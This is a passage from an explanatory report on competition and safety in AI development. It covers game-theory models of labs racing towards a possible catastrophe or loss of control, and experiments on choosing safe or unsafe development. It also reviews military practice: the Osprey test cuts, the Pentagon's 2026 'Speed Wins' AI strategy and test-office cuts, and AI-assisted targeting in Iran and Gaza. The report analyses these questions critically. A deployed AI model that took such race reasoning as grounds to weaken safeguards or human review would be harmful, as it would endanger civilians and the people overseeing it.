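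The 69-month figure is no more reliable than the others. The rule maximizes the labs' combined profits, so it leaves out customers, who would wait longer for better AI, and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. Under the rule, the labs almost stop at first, and they finish only because their computing power doubles every six months, which multiplies it nearly 3,000-fold over the period. A rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would give a takeoff of 30 months and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. Delay helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime. Without that progress, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

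### When rivals slow down on their own

In the models described so far, except that of Stafford and colleagues, competitors choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, two companies can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company's technology stays within what safety researchers can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster is possible, and it becomes more likely the further the technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

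The outcome depends on how great the danger is. If it is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the companies can pace themselves without government intervention. The leader stops at some distance beyond the safe level and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both possible equilibria, so what each company does depends on what it expects the other to do, as in Jervis's Stag Hunt. Faster safety progress and more patient companies both make pacing easier to sustain.

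Secrecy makes it harder to deter a rival from speeding up. A company that can develop its technology in private for some time before deploying it can build a bigger lead before the other notices and reacts. Openness helps in this model because a company that can see a rival speeding up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from trying. Openness also helps in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, but for a different reason. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where governments have even more to hide.

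Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. The main difference from *Racing to the Precipice* is that a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival's victory is better than a catastrophe by at most 1, the value of a safe win.

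The paper's formulas give two thresholds. Take two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper considers:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other pauses but to race if the other races.
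- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If losing is less bad, so that the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is ahead, there can also be a range in which it pauses but the other still races, hoping to overtake it.

A loss of control that killed everyone would surely be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good, so on these assumptions a government that believed in a 15 per cent risk should stop. It is doubtful whether governments believe the risk is that high. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023 as evidence that governments are becoming more worried. These show concern among researchers and the public, but a government can found an institute without slowing its AI development much. Two of the paper's seven authors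 work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition. The pause in the model is also milder than the word "moratorium" suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, but safely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because everyone suffers it whoever causes it. A state that expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous AI next month avoids nothing by waiting, whether the loss would be 10 or 10,000. Its expected loss is the same whether it deploys or waits, so only the advantage of being first affects its decision. A larger catastrophe even widens the range of cases in which rivals deploy an AI with negative expected value.

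The two papers differ on whether one state's restraint reduces the total risk. In the model of Roussel and colleagues it does, because the state that pauses may still win, and if so it wins safely. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and if one state waits, its rival takes the same risk instead. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable before a race begins, as in a RAND model in which states choose whether to accelerate, but RAND expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration. Tan proposes changing the payoffs directly, by making whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the damage and by sharing the prize with the losers.

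### Which assumptions fit ordinary military AI

All these models assume that safety reduces speed. For some military precautions it clearly does. Test flights take months, as the Osprey's developers knew when they cut theirs, and an officer who checks each target slows down the strikes. But reliability also contributes to a weapon's usefulness. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle is wasted, and an army that rushes such drones into service may fight worse than a slower rival. The trade-off is sharpest for failures too rare to show up in ordinary use, such as when a warning system works for years and then reports a nonexistent attack. A military can skip the tests for such failures without noticing any loss of performance.

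The assumption that both sides share the harm from a failure fits only a few uses of military AI. A false warning that started a nuclear war would be a disaster for both sides, and so might an autonomous vessel that provoked a battle nobody wanted. The hazard externality applies to these cases almost as Gan describes it. When logistics software fails, however, the army that bought it suffers most of the harm. That army has a reason to test the software even if no rival does, so a common rule would add little.

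None of the models includes ethical failures. If an army stops requiring human approval for strikes and kills more civilians as a result, the victims are often people whose deaths neither army takes into account. The labs in Gan's model consider a third of the harm they risk, whereas an army that cares only about winning would ignore these deaths except for the damage to its reputation and the chance of prosecution. The incentive to neglect ethics could therefore be stronger than the incentive to neglect safety in the models, even though the stakes are far smaller than extinction.

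In *Racing to the Precipice* and Tan's model, the winner takes all, or nearly all. Tan suggests that developing autonomous weapons may have this structure, but the evidence on how military AI spreads is against it. A better targeting program or guidance module gives an army an advantage, but its opponent can copy, jam or work around the technology, and the next version starts the contest again. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, such a race is less dangerous than one with a decisive winner, and openness about capabilities is more likely to help. Repeated contests also let rivals respond to restraint with restraint, as the companies do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

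The exception is combat where a small advantage in speed decides who survives, such as a ship's defence against a salvo of missiles. The commander then has a strong incentive to remove anything that slows the system down, including the human check. Enmity is also near its maximum once a war has started. On these models, the pressure to cut corners on ordinary military AI should be strongest in wartime and in the fastest kinds of combat, and much weaker in a peacetime competition to adopt better software.

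## Laboratory experiments on speed and safety

Mathematical models make assumptions about how competitors respond to one another, and experiments can measure those responses. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to race in pairs. They wanted to know whether people give up safety because the risk is low, because they like taking risks, or because of what happens during the race. Han received funding for the study from the Future of Life Institute.

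### A race between two companies

Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy" against an anonymous stranger online. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points in that round whatever the opponent did (2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one). The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

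Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Suppose a race lasts five rounds and the maximum risk is 60 per cent. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 55 points each, 5 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 106.4 points, with a 12 per cent chance (one-fifth of 60 per cent) of losing them. That is worth 93.6 points on average, while the opponent gets 4.6. But if the opponent also chooses Unsafe once, they tie again, and each can expect 49.3 points.

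The table shows a player's average earnings in a five-round race, calculated from the rules and rounded to whole points.

| Choices over five rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Unsafe once, against a player who is always Safe | 104 | 94 | 87 |
| Always Safe, against a player who is Unsafe once | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both Unsafe once | 55 | 49 | 46 |
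| Both always Unsafe | 54 | 24 | 6 |

Being slightly less safe than the opponent is very advantageous at every level of risk, as it is for evenly matched teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. If both players always choose Unsafe, they do poorly at 60 per cent risk and terribly at 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, a player whose opponent always chooses Unsafe does better by staying half a step behind and losing, because only the winner is at risk.

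### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions before collecting data. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and the results supported neither prediction.

After the first round, people chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had expected them to choose Safe more often at the higher risk. To measure attitudes to risk, each participant was also asked before the race to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how often people chose Unsafe, although the researchers had expected attitudes to risk to matter.

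The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the 60 per cent group may not be due to the lower risk, because the groups took part on different dates and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is not statistically significant.

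The other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after their predictions failed. They come from regressions on 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Most clearly, people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. In one regression, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was weaker in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance. For people who had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by only 1.3, and this effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

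The evidence about falling behind is less robust than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is statistically significant only in an analysis that controls for each player's first choice. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round tended to choose it later too.

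People also often copy an opponent's last move in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, so the copying in this study may have little to do with racing. Every pair in the study competed for the prize under the same rules. Without a group that wasn't racing, the study cannot show how much of the Unsafe behaviour the competition caused. Some people may have chosen Unsafe just for the extra 1.4 points a round, worth about 3 pence. A direct test would offer some people the same choices with no opponent to beat.

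### Experiments that vary the competition

Earlier experiments did change how competitive a contest was, but they involved gambling rather than developing technology. For *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave 192 Norwegian students 100 points each in every round and let them bet as many as they liked on a lottery. A bet had a one-in-five chance of paying four times the stake (ten times in one group), and the student with the most points at the end of the round won cash. The best strategy was to bet nothing, because a student who did so kept all 100 points and beat every opponent whose bet failed.

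Students bet anyway, and they bet more when the contest was more competitive. The average bet was 18 points with two contestants, 37 with four, and about 51 when four contestants also learned the winner's total after each round. A high winning total tended to make the others bet more in the next round, although the feedback could instead have helped them discover that betting was a mistake. They saw how well a lucky gambler had done but not how many gamblers had lost. Governments and companies may draw similar lessons from a rival that skipped tests without bad consequences.

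Adding competitors does not always increase risk-taking. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) compared two-player and eight-player contests. Each player chose how many of 100 boxes to collect, knowing that one box, if collected, would wipe out their whole collection. In some contests, a bigger collection only improved the chance of winning the prize, while in others the biggest collection always won. Players collected an average of 51 boxes in the eight-player contests that the biggest collection always won, and between 35 and 38 in the other three groups. More rivals therefore increased risk-taking only when a small lead was decisive, which fits the models in which decisive races are the most dangerous.

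Neither experiment included a group without any competition. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) comes closer, with experiments on 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Prizes for the best performers led professionals who were behind to take more risk, and also affected students. Rankings without prizes had this effect only on the professionals. People who care about their professional standing may therefore take more risk when they fall behind, even without a prize.

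Being behind does not always have the same effect, however. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) find that risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. When the gambles are linked in this way, the leader can protect a lead by copying the other player's gamble, but otherwise copying only adds risk.

Patent-race experiments measure how much people invest in winning, not how much safety they give up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested a well-known economic theory of such races and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. But *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied races with no fixed end and found that most versions tended towards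 a leader whom others no longer seriously challenged. These experiments therefore give little basis for predicting whether a company or state that falls behind will hurry, carry on as before or give up.

### The Intelligence Rising games

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, players can negotiate, spy, make treaties and go to war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. On its turn, a team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer, and it can keep these decisions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Dice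 also help determine whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, which means ignorance does not explain the result. Teams playing companies told governments that safety was important, but often neglected it until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, players commonly broke it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

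American companies in the games often resisted their government's requests to develop autonomous weapons, but in quite a few games they agreed in return for resources or favourable policies. In these cases, the pressure to give up an ethical position came from their own government's offers rather than from a rival's speed.

These results are weaker evidence than those of a controlled experiment. The study had no comparison group without a race, and the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. The three facilitators, who had helped design the game, drew the conclusions from memory. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly report how often something happened in words such as "common"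 and "quite a few".

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also report that games often went better when players paused AI development before reaching the most advanced systems. This is consistent with the finding about deployment, because those players had no such system to deploy. The result suggests that restraint may be easier before such systems are within reach, although the facilitators' views could have influenced how those games ended.

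### From paid volunteers to ministries and companies

The volunteers in the online race could earn a bonus of at most £5 and had two minutes for each decision. A defence ministry has far more at stake and more time, and it has testing offices and lawyers who can object. These differences could make it more careful than a volunteer, as long as people in a hurry cannot overrule the testers and lawyers.

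But organisations also separate the person who makes a decision from the people who suffer if it goes wrong. Volunteers who chose Unsafe risked their own winnings, whereas when the Osprey's developers cut their tests to meet a deadline, it was service members on board who died. A manager who doesn't bear the risk has less reason to be careful than the volunteers had, so the experiment could understate the problem.

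Experience doesn't necessarily help either. Rankings affected the finance professionals but not the students, while in the study of automation bias, military cadets relied on AI advice more sensibly than the public did. Neither the professionals nor the cadets were deciding whether to field a weapon before testing it properly, so it is hard to say whether officials would be more or less careful than volunteers.

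Real-world rivals also know much less about each other than the volunteers, who saw their opponent's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. A ministry can rarely observe whether a rival has skipped tests, so it relies on guesses and intelligence reports. If officials tend to match what they believe a rival is doing, an exaggerated report could lead them to cut corners that the rival had not. Better information would prevent that mistake, but it would also reveal any corners the rival really had cut. Governments and companies can also discuss a joint limit, which the volunteers could not do. The Intelligence Rising players could make agreements too, but they seldom agreed to slow down.

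The online race differs most from the models of catastrophe in who suffers the harm. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and players could avoid it by losing the race. The race therefore had no hazard externality, and volunteers might have taken more risks if part of the harm had fallen on their opponents. But some people who would gamble with their own money might refuse to endanger someone else. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

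Private risk is a closer match for ordinary military software, but an imperfect one, because unreliable software harms the army using it whether that army is winning or losing.

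## What militaries did to testing and ethical limits

The managers of the V-22 Osprey cut tests to meet a deadline, even though armed forces have good reason to test their weapons carefully.

### The Osprey's missing tests

Four Ospreys crashed during the aircraft's development, killing 30 service members, according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Nineteen of them died in April 2000, when an Osprey entered vortex ring state during a fast descent. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from Congress's audit agency to the defence secretary, reports that flight testing began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. To save time and money, managers cut one set of tests, which covered general handling as well as vortex ring state, from 103 flight conditions to 49. Pilots flew only 33 of those. The other 16 involved a heavy aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots.

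The Osprey has a rotor on each side, and if only one loses lift, the aircraft can roll over and dive. Crash investigators thought a conventional helicopter that lost lift would probably hit the ground upright. The Navy's operational testers found that the flight manual's warning to pilots was not clear enough because the tests of fast descents were incomplete. The simulator did not reproduce the loss of control.

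Full testing might not have prevented the crash. Lewis, a reporter for FlightGlobal, notes that investigators blamed pilot error and a descent far faster than the manual's limit of 800 feet a minute, though the pilots may not have known how severe the consequences of exceeding it would be. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Reports Reveal Unaddressed Osprey Risks* says that losses fell dramatically once the programme had diagnosed and fixed the problem, so the knowledge was obtainable.

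The deadline came from competition for funding within the American government. GAO explains that a programme that failed a test might lose funding, so managers had a reason to postpone difficult tests and say little about bad results. The Soviet Union had collapsed years earlier, and no other country was about to field a similar aircraft. The case is good evidence that schedule pressure can lead a military to skip tests that protect its own people. A foreign rival could add to that pressure, but the Osprey's history does not show how much.

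### American rules before 2026

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders can use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence policy act, that this does not require a person to control every shot. An officer can assess an area and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The directive's two reviews, one before development and one before use, each need the approval of three senior officials, but the deputy defence secretary can waive them for an "urgent military need".

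In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Department of the Air Force describes a 2021 memo and a later plan that set out how to apply the principles.

Practice did not match these aims. Scharre cites a 2019 RAND review that found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", so any later decline started from a fairly low level of testing. But the written rules became more detailed between 2018 and 2023, when American officials were already warning about competition with China, so rivalry does not automatically lead a government to relax its rules.

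### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a six-page AI strategy signed by Pete Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which could mean control over an AI system's goals or just agreement among Pentagon offices. His instructions are clearer:

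- Officials must eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including "test and evaluation and certification", and must weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can "waive non-statutory requirements".
- The newest AI models must be available to the armed forces "within 30 days of public release".
- Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", and the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

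The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the 2020 principles by name, but it orders officials to make all existing AI guidance consistent with the strategy. The directive and the principles are Pentagon policy, not law, so they are less protected from the board than an act of Congress would be. The demand for "any lawful use" removes limits set by companies but leaves the law of war in place. It also led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose terms were stricter than the law.

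Hegseth's choice of measurements may matter as much as his language. He asks for monthly figures on how fast projects deploy AI, and for measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not for a count of errors or accidents. Officials will rank many of the projects by speed and impact, so a manager who delays a project to investigate a rare fault will look worse, much as an Osprey manager who insisted on all 103 test conditions would have.

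The 30-day target also conflicts with Congress's timetable. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems it uses. If the Pentagon meets its target, it will have replaced many of its models several times by then.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They support much of the programme and consider many of the old barriers "long overdue for removal", but they criticise the Pentagon for not building up its ability to evaluate what it buys. In May it increased the number of leading AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff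 or facilities. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI, but did not name an office to ensure this or provide money for the work.

The strategy is the clearest documentary evidence that American officials use a race to justify less testing. The phrase "AI arms race" appears only once in it, in a paragraph about software with replaceable parts, but Hegseth calls military AI a race throughout. At the launch he said America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*. Domestic politics also influenced the document. In the passage demanding "any lawful use", Hegseth attacks diversity programmes and "Utopian Idealism", and an administration that already disliked restrictions on military AI might have relaxed them even without a rival.

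In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations also use claims of an arms race to justify lower safety standards. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later developed methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear power was acceptable. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr worked on this during a real nuclear arms race, so a race does not have to stop engineers from setting strict limits. But his limit was for power stations, which governments could regulate more openly than weapons.

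### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed its tests. The military services test their own weapons, and the office reviews their test plans and writes a separate assessment of the results.

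In a memo of 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff (*Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) instead counts authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones.

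| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also cut the weapons programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had about three programmes per civilian post before the staff cuts, nearly six just afterwards and almost four by January 2026. These ratios understate the loss because they leave out the office's contractor support, which Hegseth also ended. An August 2026 letter from Democratic members of Congress, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives a higher starting figure of 126 civilian posts, which it also attributes to GAO.

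Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. The end of one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. GAO's evidence covers the office's capacity and its staff's opinions, and does not link any accident to the cuts.

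By the end of July, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the Democrats' letter. It missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing, Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

Hegseth said he wanted to eliminate "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", save more than $300 million a year and get weapons to troops faster. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, took part in the internal review, according to the letter. Cost-cutting and domestic politics therefore explain the decision better than rivalry with China, although faster delivery of weapons later became central to the AI strategy.

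In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), a former senior official said the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services would still test it, and that a change in testing standards would be more worrying. That was a reasonable view in May 2025, but the January strategy then directed officials to treat testing requirements as possible barriers. The services came under more pressure to hurry just as the independent office had become smaller.

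### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Some members of Congress want to put limits on military AI into law, where the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, approved in June 2026, would require human judgement over the use of force and ways for operators to stop an autonomous weapon. It would also require realistic testing, records of how a system selected its targets and a database of failures and near misses. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though AI could still help choose nuclear targets. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill gives much of the testing work to the reduced test office, whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

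The House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but is broader in one respect. It would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That could bring systems such as Maven under a policy written for weapons. The committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly, so it evidently considered speed and safety compatible.

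Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a joint text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. It appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which has sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of the office's annual reports, regional test centres, and areas for testing small drones. More places to test could reduce delays without lowering standards. The text still needed votes in both chambers, so the committees' proposals from June were not yet law.

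Domestic politics also explains much of this activity. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. The June presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The rewrite could loosen the policy or merely update it.

### Targeting in Iran and Gaza

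In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry, who cite the Washington Post. Although that averages one target every 86 seconds, each could have had an hour of review if 42 officers had been working in parallel around the clock. The published totals of targets and strikes do not show how many officers checked the targets, how long they took or how many proposals they rejected. The totals also do not separate civilian deaths caused by a bad AI proposal from those with other causes.

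There is more testimony about human review in Gaza, but the Israeli military disputes it. In November 2023 the military acknowledged that it used a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. The more serious allegations concern Lavender, a system that reportedly rates how likely individual people are to be militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine. By these accounts:

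- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man.
- The army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong.
- Early in the war, commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant.

If the 10 per cent figure applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Several officers gave detailed, similar accounts, so the allegations deserve to be taken seriously, but outsiders would need the army's records to confirm them.

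If the accounts are accurate, human approval had become little more than a formality, which is what researchers on automation bias fear. But commanders, not software, decided how many civilians they were prepared to kill. War was the main cause of the change. The officers said their superiors pressed them to find more targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and AI made it possible to meet that demand. An AI race cannot explain the change, since Hamas had no comparable technology.

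The war with Iran was not a contest between AI powers either. The United States had built Maven long before, partly with stronger rivals in mind, and the war gave commanders a reason to use it at full speed.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, competition between the two sides has reduced human control more directly. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. One response is for the pilot to choose a target and for software to steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest. Better jamming by one side therefore gives the other a reason to automate more. Steckler found that the drones still need human pilots, which suggests that most of this automation affects steering rather than the choice of whom to attack.

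In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had, on a small scale, found and attacked Russian targets without human help. The company had a commercial reason to advertise this ability. Such claims are hard to check because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. This also makes it hard to estimate how many civilians autonomous drones have killed by mistake.

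Human pilots carried out the best-documented drone attacks on civilians in this war. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on video. Human control alone does not make the use of a weapon ethical, although it makes it easier to hold someone responsible.

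### What is known about China

In 2021 the Chinese government published a position paper on military AI that called for weapons to remain under human control. China's later proposals at the United Nations would restrict only a narrow class of autonomous weapons. They describe an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human control, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be restricted, a manufacturer could avoid the restriction by adding a way to stop the weapon after it starts.

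Chinese military writers discuss both the attractions of AI and its faults. Some expect a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war, and found that defence experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. American testers have similar concerns. But such articles may have little influence on policy, and their authors may exaggerate problems to attract research money.

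Evidence about Chinese practice is much thinner. The US National Security Commission on AI predicted in 2021 that China and Russia would probably field AI systems that had been tested less rigorously than comparable American ones. Scharre considers it "undoubtedly true" that both countries care less about safety and ethics. The commission and Scharre may be right, but a rival's prediction is weak evidence of what Chinese testers do. China has no public equivalent of GAO's audits, and its military rarely publishes information about failed tests.

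Because of this difference in openness, Chinese officials can read about the cuts to the American test office and conclude that the United States is hurrying, while American officials know little about Chinese testing and can assume the worst. Either belief could persuade officials to lower their own standards.

### Reliability, delay and precision

Commanders have strong reasons to want reliable weapons. Scharre notes that military equipment is often tougher than its commercial equivalent, even when this makes it heavier or harder to use. But armed forces accept accidents as part of their work. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Slow procurement does not guarantee careful testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet production began before its first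 test flight.

Delays in supplying equipment can also kill. In February 2005, US Marines in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles designed to withstand roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not start buying them in large numbers until 2007. Researchers disagree about how many lives the vehicles saved. The Senate Appropriations Committee similarly says that military operations in 2026 exposed slow purchasing of new technology. An AI system that detects incoming drones might save lives even if it has some faults, as long as soldiers know what those faults are.

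Good testing need not take longer, however. In its 2001 letter, GAO found that successful developers test early and deliver better products in less time, because faults cost more to fix after production has begun. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start and test weapons repeatedly during development. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The trade-off between speed and safety may therefore be weaker in practice than in the mathematical models, at least for faults that early tests can find.

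Better precision could spare civilians, since a drone that reaches its target is less likely to hit the house next door. But total harm also depends on the number of attacks. If AI halves the number of civilians killed per strike but lets an army strike three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. And if the intelligence behind an attack is wrong, a more accurate weapon is more likely to kill the wrong person. Whether civilians benefit depends on whether commanders use AI to choose targets more carefully, not just to find more of them.

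Armed forces can keep high safety standards even in a dangerous rivalry. In 1963, during the nuclear arms race, the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The US Navy responded by creating SUBSAFE, a strict programme for checking that submarines can stay watertight and return to the surface. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Soviet submarines had far more accidents. Both navies were in the same race, so the difference must have come largely from how each was run.

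## What AI companies did to their safety and military-use rules

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, which have their own rules. Usage policies and contracts limit what a customer may do with a model. Frontier safety policies describe what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous, for example because it can help people make biological weapons. Competition could weaken both kinds of rules. Companies publish many of these documents, so anyone can compare successive versions.

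### OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2025

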